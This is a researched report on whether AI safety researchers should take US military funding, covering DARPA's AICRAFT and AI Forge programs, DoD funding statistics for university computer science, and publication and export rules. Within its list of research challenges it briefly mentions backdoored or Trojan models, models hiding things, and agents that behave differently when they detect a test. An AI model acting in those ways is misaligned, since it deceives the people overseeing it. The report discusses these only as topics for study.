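# Should AI safety researchers accept military research funding?

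## Who offers military money for AI safety research, and for what work?

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, and how to limit the harm when they do not. AI companies, private foundations and civilian science agencies fund much of it. In the United States, defense and intelligence agencies also fund some of it, because they want to use AI where a wrong output can kill someone and do not yet trust it there.

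Researchers disagree about whether to take this money. Those in favor argue that armed forces will adopt AI whatever researchers do, and that reliable systems are better than unreliable ones. Those against reply that the research helps armed forces field systems they would otherwise have held back, and some of them do not want to do any military work. Similar disputes divided American universities during the Vietnam War and again in the 1980s, when many physicists and computer scientists refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defense program.

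Much of the disagreement depends on what a particular offer involves, and offers vary widely. Two offers from 2026 show how much, both from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA funds high-risk research for the Department of Defense (DoD), which official documents since 2025 also call the Department of War.

### AICRAFT

Early in 2026 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, invited researchers to apply to AICRAFT, a project that DARPA pays for and AE Studio runs. Alignment research is the attempt to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each a managed team of machine-learning engineers for two weeks. The researcher would bring an idea and about two hours a week of guidance, and the engineers would put in sixty hours or more, with cloud computing and access to commercial models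 provided. At the end the researcher would receive a report of the results and a $1,000 stipend, and AE Studio would recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months.

The six stipends total only $6,000, so the main offer is engineering time. AE Studio hypothesized that alignment researchers have more ideas than they can test, and that the United States has far more general machine-learning engineers than alignment specialists. If one specialist can direct a team in a couple of hours a week, the field can test many more ideas without first training more specialists. So AE Studio asked for 500-word abstracts on risky hypotheses that had no other outlet, with an account of what two weeks of work could reveal.

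AE Studio was also open about a political aim. AICRAFT is a "seedling", DARPA's term for a small exploratory project, and AE Studio told applicants that its success would strengthen the case for government spending on alignment at a scale that private philanthropy cannot reach. Anyone who joined was therefore helping to make that case as well as testing an idea. One reader of the invitation objected that no one is more dangerous than a military when it comes to misusing AI. A defender of the project replied that the work counted as basic research.

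Prospective applicants had more practical worries. AE Studio told them that it would evaluate the proposals itself, but it hesitated to describe a winning one. One person asked who would own the results (AE Studio, the researcher or the government), what would happen to the data and code, and what obstacles there were to publication. AE Studio promised a report in its published terms but left the other questions open, and it does not seem to have answered them publicly since. This matters because if a pilot produces a new training method, most of its value to other researchers lies in the code and data, and they may not be able to repeat the work from a report alone. Neither AE Studio nor DARPA appears to have published the results of the six pilots.

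### AI Forge

AI Forge is a far larger offer, and it began as White House policy. According to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use "in defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake" (quoted in the trade publication Breaking Defense). To address this, the plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

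DARPA built the program with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research at American universities, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests commercial AI models. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight companies that develop the most capable AI models and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of fifteen research problems, *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, which DARPA released on June 1 and plans to revise every six months. DARPA names no universities among the workshop's participants, although universities are meant to do the research.

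They compete for awards that DARPA calls Project Ventures, each lasting up to a year. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that accompanied the list, said the agency expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. For the first round, *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the program's online platform, gives a tighter limit of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads. Applicants estimate their computing needs separately. The computing may attract many academic groups as much as the cash, since DARPA promises access to models and computing power on the scale that frontier companies use.

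CAISI receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Seven AI Forge projects at the first-round cap would cost more than CAISI's entire annual budget. Researchers who would rather do this work for the government's civilian AI testers than for the military currently have very little opportunity to do so.

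(Names in this area have become unstable. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in NIST's listing, NIST being its parent institute. In November the DoD's central AI office, another AI Forge sponsor, became the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) traces the change to an executive order on terminology. The technologies and the existing programs stayed as they were.)

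DARPA deals with the universities through Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works mainly on national security. Riverside posts the calls for proposals, collects the submissions and negotiates a subcontract with each winner. A Governing Council decides which teams may present at a "Pitch Day" and which of those get the money. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, of which only NSF and CAISI are civilian. The rest are military or intelligence organizations, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command. NSF's involvement doesn't give the program a separate civilian purpose, because NSF describes the program's aims in almost the same words as DARPA does.

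### The terms of AI Forge

In its June request, DARPA expected to limit key personnel, such as the principal investigators who lead a project, to US citizens and permanent residents. The first-round rules were somewhat looser for everyone else. For example, a researcher on an H-1B work visa could serve as technical lead, though not as principal investigator. According to GovSignals, every foreign participant, including permanent residents, had to file a written justification and two identity documents and get approval before the team could pitch. American AI laboratories rely heavily on graduate students from abroad, so a group leader who applies may be taking on a project that some of their own students can't easily join.

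AI Forge has clear terms on ownership, unlike AICRAFT. DARPA wants participants to share the intellectual property from each project, preferably under a liberal open-source license, and it told universities that could not accept this not to respond. These terms are more open than many people would expect from a military funder. Under such a license, a civilian hospital, a critic of the DoD and a weapons manufacturer can all use the code on the same terms.

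It is less clear how much of the work could be secret. DARPA describes it as fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and under its general award guidance, it expects no publication restrictions on such work. Yet in the June request DARPA also asked each university whether it could support classified research or research involving controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which the government requires its holders to protect. It also asked about partnerships with defense contractors and for evidence that the university's inventions had been used in products or military programs. These questions do not make AI Forge projects secret, and GovSignals told first-round applicants that all proposed work must meet the requirements for fundamental research. DARPA most likely wanted to know which universities could take on more sensitive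 work later, or could do non-public follow-up work on published results.

The terms also leave the decision to apply with university administrations. DARPA accepted one response per university to the request for information, required authorization from the provost or the vice president for research, and would not review submissions from individual faculty members. *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* describes the central research office at the University of Colorado Boulder collecting material from across the campus and preparing the reply. In the competition, each university could submit one abstract on one challenge, with a signed letter of endorsement from its administration. A professor therefore needs the university's consent to lead an AI Forge project, but the university can join the forum even if its professors object. Independent AI safety nonprofits cannot lead a project because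 only US universities and military academies are eligible, though a university may bring in outside partners with Riverside Research's approval.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses and called them a "nationwide academic mobilization". That description is generous, because answering the questionnaire committed nobody to anything. But the program has had no trouble getting universities' attention, and the participating institutions include MIT, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first round had closed by late August, and the platform then showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. In October, DARPA's program page still listed no winners. The second list of challenges had come out by then, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gave October 23 as the date for the next schedule.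 For now, AI Forge can be judged only by its terms and stated aims, because there is no research to assess.

### What the research is about

AI Forge sorts its problems into groups that DARPA calls thrusts. The first list had three thrusts, and the second has four.

| Thrust | First list (June 2026) | Second list (autumn 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Causal explanation of model behavior; tracing failures that emerge over many steps; automated explanation; explaining AI agents; evaluating AI that does science | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
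| AI control | Steerability; provenance of AI components; secure sandboxing; control during operation; evaluations that predict performance | Enforcing authorized bounds; verifying steerability as objectives change; controlling autonomous research |
| Adversarial robustness | Compromised training data; adaptive attackers; systems of many agents; systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Preserving the mission against adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available through a compromise |
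| AI assurance | (not a separate thrust) | Verifying scientific results beyond human expertise; keeping up the case for trusting a system over time |

Both problems in the fourth thrust have close counterparts in the first list, where DARPA had listed them under interpretability and control, so the thrust is less new than it looks. The bigger change is that DARPA replaced the original fifteen challenges with nine broader ones.

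Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. An attacker can alter what the system sees, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign so that a vision model misreads it. An attacker can also tamper with the training data to plant a backdoor, or Trojan, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Defense and intelligence agencies funded this work well before AI Forge, in programs such as TrojAI, on Trojans, and DARPA's GARD, on deceptive inputs.

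Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. Some methods look inside the model for the components that produce an output, and others draw conclusions from its behavior alone. DARPA complains that many existing methods show only correlation. They can show that a feature was active when the model made a decision, but not whether it caused the decision. Military operators need causal explanations to predict what a system will do under new conditions, and safety researchers need almost exactly the same thing to find out whether a model is hiding something.

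DARPA covers alignment under AI control rather than in a thrust of its own. It defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and its description includes two standard alignment problems. In goal misspecification, developers train a model on an objective that fails to capture what they meant. In goal misgeneralization, a model behaves well in training but goes wrong in a new situation.

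The "human" in that definition soon becomes an "operator", which is a natural choice for a military sponsor and narrows the problem. A system that carries out its operator's intent counts as well controlled, whatever that intent is. Some people use "alignment" more broadly, to require that a system also refuse unlawful or monstrous orders. None of the fifteen challenges in the first list includes this requirement.

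Many of DARPA's challenges cover ordinary topics in AI safety, such as backdoors, deceptive models and agents that behave differently when they detect a test. Others reflect its military purpose more clearly. One application DARPA wants from its sandboxing challenge is an agent that can work across different levels of classification without leaking data between them. DARPA also holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning while in use outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to solve the resulting security problems. A researcher who suspects that nobody should field such systems yet would disagree with the brief from the start.

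DARPA justifies the program by saying that industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. The claim is plausible for agents that handle classified data, but much weaker for interpretability or backdoors, which several frontier companies study with their own money. In its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA also hypothesizes that this kind of research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The agency therefore judges safety research partly by whether it makes wider use of AI possible. Supporters and opponents of military funding can both cite this hypothesis.

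### The agencies and how they pay

DARPA does little research in-house. Its program managers, who usually serve for a few years, pick a problem, publish a call for proposals and pay outside teams, known as performers, to work on it for a fixed period. AI is a large part of what it funds. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports more than $2 billion of AI investment since 2018 and more than thirty programs exploring AI techniques. Most of that is not safety research in any sense used in this report, though DARPA says its more recent AI Forward initiative focuses on trustworthiness.

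CLARA, which DARPA opened to proposals in early 2026, is a more typical program for the agency than AI Forge. It centers on one technical idea, while AI Forge has a list of problems, a membership and a pitch competition. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA's goal as combining machine learning with automated reasoning, so that a system's conclusions come with logical proofs that people can check.

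The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does for the intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the DoD. It is not part of the DoD, which matters to researchers who object to weapons but not to intelligence work, or vice versa. IARPA ran TrojAI and is one of AI Forge's sponsors.

The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own research offices, which tend to support longer and more open-ended projects at universities. The Army Research Office recently awarded a team led by the University of Maryland $7.5 million over five years to study astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that might inspire new kinds of AI, according to the news roundup *All AI News and AI Intelligence*. This is not safety research, but it shows that the military funds work far removed from combat. The award averages $1.5 million a year for the whole team, which equals AI Forge's first-round cap for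 a single one-year project.

A single DARPA program can fund research through grants, contracts and cooperative agreements. Under a grant, the agency supports work that a researcher has proposed, asks for reports, and otherwise mostly leaves the researcher alone. Under a contract, the government buys specified work and can hold the performer to it. A cooperative agreement resembles a grant, except that agency staff take a substantial part in the project. Knowing that money comes from DARPA therefore doesn't tell a researcher how closely anyone will supervise the work. The sponsor's control over the choice of problem is more consistent. In a DARPA program, the manager chooses the question before anyone applies, whereas a scientist who applies for a typical NSF grant chooses the question and persuades outside experts that it deserves an answer.

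AI Forge mixes these traditions. Teams compete project by project, with a technical review and a pitch. Unlike at NSF, the problems come from a list that government and industry drew up together, and the program's Governing Council makes the final choice. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, argues that the forum in effect clears universities in advance, so that projects can start without the full merit review NSF is known for. This is only partly right, because each project still has to pass a technical review and compete with others.

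### The decision at issue

This report considers the choice facing AI safety researchers and heads of research groups at universities and nonprofits who could continue with other funding or work on another problem. It also discusses university administrators, because their rules and signatures can allow or block military funding. Employees of AI companies that sell models to the military and engineers at weapons manufacturers face different choices.

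The money comes from an award by DARPA, IARPA or one of the military research offices, either directly or through an intermediary such as AE Studio or Riverside Research. An intermediary changes who is named on the agreement and can change the terms considerably, but the same agency or office still pays.

The work is research on robustness, interpretability, alignment or control that the researcher could in principle publish and that civilians could also use. This excludes designing weapons, but whether safety research ends up contributing to them is still relevant. The question is whether an AI safety researcher should accept military funding for this work, and on what conditions. There is no reason to expect the same answer for four hours of advice to AE Studio's engineers and for a year spent making AI agents dependable enough for military operations.

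## How much academic computer science does defense money pay for?

A researcher who turns down military money usually has to find other money, and how hard that is depends partly on how much of the field the DoD already funds. In fiscal year 2024, American universities spent about $2.6 billion of federal money on computer science research, and 44% of it came from the DoD. The source is *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the part of NSF that surveys research spending.

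NCSES also asks the agencies how much they commit to universities. Its *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions* puts the DoD's share at 20% in the same year, less than half the previous figure.

| Computer science, fiscal 2024 | What universities report spending | What agencies report committing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All federal agencies | $2,597 million | $1,437 million |
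| DoD | $1,151 million (44%) | $294 million (20%) |
| NSF | $910 million (35%) | $866 million (60%) |
| Who assigns the field | The university | The agency |
| Development work | Included | Excluded |

The two amounts for NSF nearly match, but the two for the DoD differ by a factor of four and account for about three quarters of the gap between the totals. Working out how much computer science depends on the military therefore requires explaining why the DoD amounts differ so much.

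### Why the two figures differ

One possible explanation for the discrepancy is labeling. The Air Force committed $613 million to university research in fiscal 2024 but labeled only $1.7 million of it as computer science and most of the rest as engineering. Yet the University of Dayton alone reported spending $33 million of DoD money on computer science, and its awards include an $88 million Air Force project on autonomous systems, according to Inside Higher Ed. Some of Dayton's money may have come from elsewhere in the DoD, but the Air Force and the universities clearly use the term "computer science" differently.

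Labels can't be the main explanation, though, because they only move money between fields. Across all fields, universities reported spending $10.2 billion of DoD money, while the DoD reported committing $2.3 billion to university research. That gap is slightly wider than the one in computer science.

A better explanation is that the second series leaves out development (turning research into working products and processes), while universities include it in what they report. According to separate NCSES figures, agencies committed another $287 million to universities for computer science development. Even if all of it came from the DoD, the DoD's share of the combined total would rise only to 34%, and its commitments would still be about half of what universities say they spent.

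Subcontracts probably explain much of the remainder. When the DoD hires a company and the company hires a university, the university reports the money as coming from the DoD, but the DoD most likely records the company as the recipient. NSF pays universities directly far more often, which would explain why its two figures are so close.

Two other differences look too small to matter much. Universities sometimes pass federal money to each other, and both then report it (NCSES, 2025), but universities received only about $6 billion this way in fiscal 2024, out of $117.7 billion in total research spending. Agencies also commit money before universities spend it, and the two use different fiscal years, but these timing differences should mostly even out over several years.

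The 44% figure is the better guide to how much of the field depends on defense money, because it includes salaries the DoD pays through contractors. The 20% figure is closer to the DoD's share of the money that agencies give universities directly for research alone.

The share has not changed much recently. It was 45% in fiscal 2023, when universities spent $1,089 million of DoD money on computer science, according to NCSES's figures on DoD-financed research. Two years are too few to show a trend, though. Federal spending on university computer science was $2.0 billion in fiscal 2020, according to NCSES's *Total and federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, and had risen by 30% by 2024, before inflation. The DoD's spending rose more slowly than the federal total in fiscal 2024. NCSES's survey page scheduled the fiscal 2025 results for release on November 24, 2026, so the share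 may need revising.

These percentages leave out money from companies, foundations, states and the universities themselves. With that money included, the DoD paid for about 30% of university computer science research in fiscal 2023, which is still a large share by academic standards. In the life sciences, the DoD supplies only 5% of federal funding because the National Institutes of Health supply so much. Computer science is more like engineering, where the DoD supplies 45% of federal funding.

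### Which universities depend on it

Five universities spent 53% of the DoD's computer science money in fiscal 2024, according to NCSES's ranking of universities by DoD funding. They were Johns Hopkins ($228 million), Georgia Tech ($168 million), the University of Southern California ($94 million), Penn State ($63 million) and Carnegie Mellon ($60 million). The first four each run a university-affiliated research center (UARC), a unit with a long-term DoD contract to maintain particular capabilities. Johns Hopkins's UARC is the Applied Physics Laboratory, which has little in common with an ordinary computer science department.

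These centers raise the national average. In fiscal 2023, the DoD supplied 76% of federal computer science funding at Johns Hopkins and 83% at Georgia Tech. Excluding those two universities lowers the DoD's national share from 45% to 37%. The lower figure is probably closer to a typical professor's experience, although it still includes the smaller centers.

A low figure in this table doesn't show that a university's AI researchers avoid military funding. In fiscal 2024, Harvard reported $1.5 million of DoD computer science spending, Stanford $5.7 million, and Berkeley only $19,000. The Berkeley figure is not a believable measure of what its computer scientists receive, because they share a department with the electrical engineers and Berkeley reported $32 million of DoD money under engineering. The University of Michigan similarly reported $43,000 under computer science and $64 million under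 engineering.

Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the DoD, according to a university source cited by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a critical study of the DoD's calls for proposals. They also cite a claim that only two universities receive more DoD money, but NCSES ranks Carnegie Mellon fifteenth, with $107 million.

The likely reason is the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center that Carnegie Mellon runs for the DoD. NCSES surveys such centers separately. Inside Higher Ed reports that the institute's contract was worth $2.7 billion over five years. If spread evenly, that is $540 million a year, five times as much as the rest of the university gets from the DoD. Adding it would lift Carnegie Mellon from fifteenth place to third.

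But adding the institute would also raise the DoD's share of the university's federal research money to nearly 80%. Without the institute, the share is about 38%, comparing DoD spending in 2024 with the $280 million of federal research spending that NCSES recorded for Carnegie Mellon in 2023. So most likely the 42% excludes the institute and the third-place ranking includes it. In computer science alone, the same rough comparison gives 44%, so Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists depend on the DoD about as much as academic computer scientists nationwide.

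### How little of the defense budget this is

Funding that is very important to a computer science department is a small part of the DoD's spending. Most of the DoD's research and development budget goes to later stages than basic research (labeled 6.1) and applied research (6.2), such as prototypes and improvements to systems already in use. Widder and colleagues, using figures for 2022 from the Congressional Research Service, report that basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of that budget. Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, so it made up less than 2.5%.

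In 2022, the DoD accounted for 41% of federal research and development funding. In fiscal 2024 it committed $93.2 billion, or 46% of the federal total, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24*. The two percentages may rest on different measures, so they don't prove that the DoD's share rose. The DoD committed about 2.4% of its fiscal 2024 research and development total ($2.3 billion) to university research, including about 0.3% to research it labeled computer science.

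The dependence is therefore mostly on the universities' side. If the DoD stopped funding university computer science, it would save a very small share of its budget, but many departments would have to lay people off. This limits the financial pressure a department can put on the DoD by threatening to refuse its funding. A department may have more bargaining power if it has expertise that the DoD cannot easily find elsewhere.

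### Counting papers instead of dollars

Authors usually name their funders at the end of a paper, so another approach is to count how many papers in a sample of machine learning research list a defense agency. The result depends on how one counts papers with several funders.

Suppose that in a sample of ten papers, nine list NSF as their only funder and the tenth lists DARPA, NSF and a private foundation. Whole counting gives each funder full credit for every paper that names it, so DARPA gets 10%, NSF 100% and the foundation 10%. These shares correctly add up to 120%, because whole counting measures how many papers a funder had any part in, and the tenth paper counts once for each of its three funders.

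Under fractional counting, the three funders split the tenth paper equally. DARPA and the foundation each get a third of a paper, or 3.3% of the sample, and NSF gets 93.3%. The shares now add up to 100%, but the equal split is a guess. If DARPA paid $400,000 toward the tenth paper, NSF $80,000 and the foundation $20,000, DARPA supplied 80% of the money. Readers couldn't learn this from the paper, because acknowledgments almost never give amounts.

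Whole counting is better for estimating how many researchers have a financial tie to the military, while fractional counting is better for estimating how much of the field's output the military supports. Whole counting gives the higher figure, so a critic who wants a large number will prefer it and a defender will prefer fractional counting. A percentage of papers therefore means little unless the counting rule is given with it.

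Both methods also depend on authors naming the original funder. Someone who joined AICRAFT, for example, might thank AE Studio for its engineers in a paper without mentioning DARPA. A search for defense agencies' names would miss that paper. It could also miss a paper by a student whose stipend came from a defense contract held by someone else in their research group.

### What the counts miss

Even a university may have trouble counting its defense awards. *Inside UC Irvine's growing ties to defense-funded research*, an article in the University of California, Irvine's campus newspaper, *New University*, drew on a DoD database that listed 79 engineering and 16 computer science grants to the university since 2016. The university's research office told the newspaper it had found about 1,060 defense awards, eleven times as many.

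The two numbers measure different things. The newspaper counted grants in two fields from the database, while the research office also counted subcontracts, contracts and cooperative agreements, apparently in every field. The office separately identified 124 projects that the DoD funded directly. If those are among the 1,060 awards, nearly nine in ten awards reached Irvine through some other organization. Critics who relied on the database and administrators who quoted only direct awards would both miss most of the university's ties to the military.

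Where both are available, dollars are a better measure of dependence than the number of awards. The dollar amounts agree much better than the award counts. The 16 computer science grants came to just over $20 million, or roughly $2 million a year, and Irvine reported $2.8 million of DoD computer science spending to NCSES for fiscal 2024. A single project can also be worth more than dozens of small awards. TIPPERS, an Irvine system that tracks people's locations inside buildings while trying to protect their privacy, received $5.2 million from DARPA and the Air Force's research laboratory, an amount equal to about a quarter of the total for all 16 grants.

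A larger omission from the university figures is federally funded research centers such as the Software Engineering Institute. These centers spent $7.1 billion of DoD money in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *Federally financed R&D expenditures from federal agencies*. Universities run only some of them, but the sum is about 70% of what universities reported spending from the DoD a year earlier. The university figures do include UARCs, so two universities that do similar work for the DoD can look very different in the statistics if one does it at a UARC and the other at a federally funded center.

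Intelligence money is harder to trace. NCSES asks universities to report funding from six large agencies by name and the rest as "other", which would normally include money from IARPA. In computer science, this category came to $197 million in fiscal 2024. If all of it had come from intelligence agencies, the combined defense and intelligence share would have been 52% instead of 44%. The true figure must be lower, because the category also includes civilian bodies such as the Department of Commerce. The series on what agencies commit does not list IARPA or the Central Intelligence Agency separately.

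### The share of AI safety research

None of these statistics shows how much AI safety research the military pays for. NCSES treats computer science as a single field, so a project on backdoors in neural networks goes into the same total as one on databases. Widder and colleagues report that the DoD requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, but that sum isn't limited to universities and includes work unrelated to safety.

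The 44% is not a reliable guide to AI safety funding, because it leaves out the foundations and AI companies that fund much of the field. AI Forge is also small compared with the DoD's other computer science funding. Ten projects at the first-round limit of $1.5 million would cost $15 million, about 1.3% of the DoD money that universities spent on computer science in fiscal 2024. The DoD could therefore be a minor funder of AI safety even if it is the largest federal funder of academic computer science.

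Measuring the military's share of funding properly would require deciding which work counts as safety research. DARPA's definition includes papers on making image classifiers resist tampering, but some alignment researchers would leave them out. It would also require tracing money through intermediaries and finding a way to include research inside AI companies, which often has no outside grant to acknowledge. Depending on those choices, the same field could look heavily dependent on military money or almost independent of it.

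## What conditions come with basic and applied defense research money?

The part of the DoD's budget that pays for a project and the agreement the university signs help determine who can work on the project and whether the team can publish its findings. Other rules limit which foreign institutions the team can work with, and in 2026 the DoD began to press universities much harder on this.

### The budget categories

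The DoD sorts its research and development spending into eight categories, numbered 6.1 to 6.8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*. AI safety researchers are unlikely to deal with anything beyond 6.3. The DoD's Financial Management Regulation defines the categories, and the definitions also appear in the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022).

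- Basic research (6.1) aims to understand something "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", though it has to relate to long-term national security needs. Universities do much of it.
- Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet "a recognized and specific need". Researchers may build rough hardware to see whether an idea is feasible, but they stop short of developing a particular military system. Universities, companies and the military's own laboratories all do this work.
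- In advanced technology development (6.3), teams build components, combine them into prototypes and test those in the field or in simulation. Successful projects are supposed to lead to something the armed forces can buy. Companies do most of this work, and they sometimes hire a university for part of it.

Interpretability research could fall into any of these categories. Working out how an image model represents vehicles would fit 6.1. Building a tool that warns an analyst when the model relies on the wrong part of an image would fit 6.2. Installing the tool in a prototype drone and flying it over a test range would fit 6.3.

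The boundary between basic (6.1) and applied (6.2) research is especially blurry. Under the DoD's rules for some research agreements, applied research "may not be fully distinguishable from the related basic research" (Code of Federal Regulations (2012)). The number on an award may therefore depend as much on which budget the program manager had available as on the science. Researchers can't reliably guess the number from the topic, so it is worth asking.

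### The right to publish

The main rule on publication dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was getting military technology from American universities. The DoD and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The study found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

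In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. If an agency wants to keep the results of federally funded fundamental research secret, it has to classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before making the award. Agencies must also review their awards periodically for possible classification, so even a basic research grant carries a small risk that its results will later be classified.

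The directive makes an exception for statutory restrictions. Some observers distrusted it from the start. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

In practice, the trouble came mostly from individual awards. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which both represent research universities, surveyed twenty of them. AAU and COGR (2008) reported that DoD agencies and contractors were adding clauses to fundamental research awards that improperly restricted publication and the participation of foreign nationals. Their task force analyzed 138 instances of restrictive language, 105 of which involved proposed limits on publication. Because the task force counted only awards with such clauses, these numbers don't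 measure how common the clauses were. Still, contracting offices sought these restrictions despite a national policy of openness.

The DoD responded with a memo in 2008 and a stronger one in 2010, the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), signed by Ashton Carter, then its head of acquisition. The 2010 memo ties the policy to the budget categories:

- 6.1 work counts as fundamental research whether a university or a company does it.
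- 6.2 work counts if a university does it on campus. The exception is for rare cases in which the work is highly likely to reveal critical details of military systems or manufacturing, and the agreement records the restrictions.
- For 6.3 and later categories, officials may allow unrestricted research but don't have to.

If work counts as fundamental, DoD officials should not manage it in a way that subjects it to publication limits, export controls or restrictions on foreign researchers. Carter expected exceptions to be extremely rare and required senior approval for them. In *DoD support of university research*, a post for fellow computer scientists, Lazowska (2010) summarized the policy as no prepublication reviews, no export controls and no problems over foreign researchers.

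An independent AI safety nonprofit has no campus, so its applied (6.2) research doesn't automatically count as fundamental. It would have to negotiate for freedoms that a university professor doing the same work should get by default. The 2010 DoD memo doesn't bind IARPA, which is outside the department, but NSDD-189 applies to every federal agency.

### When the DoD has to approve a paper

A researcher under contract also has to check for DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in the DoD's procurement rules, numbered 252.204-7000. It appears in contracts and their subcontracts, but not in ordinary grants.

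The clause starts from the opposite presumption to NSDD-189. A contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related program, to anyone outside its own organization. There are three exceptions:

- The contracting officer, the official who manages the agreement for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and the project involves no information that the DoD requires contractors to protect.

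Unless an exception applies, the restriction covers code, conference talks, blog posts and drafts emailed to colleagues at other universities, as well as journal papers. The contractor has to request approval at least ten business days before the planned release and identify what it wants to release and why. According to the Department of Defense, two respondents objected to a longer proposed notice period of 45 days when the clause was revised in 2013. The clause doesn't specify grounds on which the officer must approve or refuse a request. It also sets no deadline for the officer's answer, and a slow answer can harm a machine learning group with a conference deadline nearly as much as a refusal.

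The exception for fundamental research requires a written determination. Suppose a professor takes a 6.2 contract for work on campus. The work is almost certainly fundamental under the 2010 memo, but if nobody obtained the determination, her contract still requires approval for every paper. She would have a good argument that the DoD was breaking its own policy, but she would already have signed the contract.

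Some sponsors ask only to see a draft before publication. Letting a sponsor comment is much less serious than letting it block publication, and a university should make sure the agreement allows only comments.

### Controlled information and export rules

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) can close off a project that would otherwise be open. CUI might include technical details of a military sensor, for example, or a list of known weaknesses in a system already in use. Contractors that hold such information for the DoD must meet a federal computer security standard, NIST SP 800-171. The DoD was due to begin the next phase of expanding security certification for contractors in November 2026, but it suspended that phase in July, according to a Department of War memo (2026). The security standard still applies, and DoD offices can still ask contractors to assess themselves.

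Meeting the standard is a burden for an academic group, which may have to keep the data on machines separate from the shared cluster. The effect on publication is more serious. Under the disclosure clause, research that involves protected defense information can't count as fundamental. If a team accepts one controlled dataset from a sponsor to make its experiments more realistic, every result of the project could fall under the approval rule. A team that wants to use the dataset and still publish its main results without approval could run the controlled experiments as a separate project and keep the main one on public data.

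Export controls are laws that require a license to send certain technology abroad. They also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign student can count as exporting it to the student's country. Fundamental research at universities has an exemption, which COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) traces to NSDD-189. The exemption generally covers the knowledge the research produces, but it doesn't automatically cover controlled equipment or documents that a sponsor brings in.

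The exemption also depends on the freedom to publish. A university that lets its sponsor veto papers may lose the exemption and then have to check whether its foreign students need licenses, which was one reason AAU and COGR objected to restrictive clauses. Many general machine learning methods would not require a license, but a model trained on data from a military radar might.

### Foreign partners

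The DoD limits whom a research team can work with, even when the team is free to publish all its results. Before making a fundamental research award, the DoD reviews the project for conflicts of interest connected with foreign influence, according to *DoD Research Security Requirements*, the University of California, San Francisco's guidance for its researchers. Reviewers can look at the researchers' affiliations, funding and collaborations.

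Section 1286 of the 2019 defense authorization act sets a firmer limit. Under it, the DoD lists foreign institutions that it considers a threat to American research. The July 2026 version has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Many are military academies, but the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* also includes Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Science and Technology of China, Moscow State University and Sharif University of Technology. It also includes Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, though not the university as a whole. That center has held talks with American experts on military AI, so the list affects people who work on AI governance as well as those who train models.

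The DoD may not fund fundamental research at a university if it involves collaboration with a listed institution or its employees, or uses the institution's equipment. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the statute as barring awards "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research in collaboration with a covered entity". A senior DoD official can waive the ban in individual cases.

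As worded, the ban applies only to the project the DoD pays for. A professor could still use other money to write a different paper with a colleague at Fudan. But the DoD warns that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution is a "compliance risk" that could hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal funding. Cautious researchers or university lawyers may therefore avoid collaborations that the law allows.
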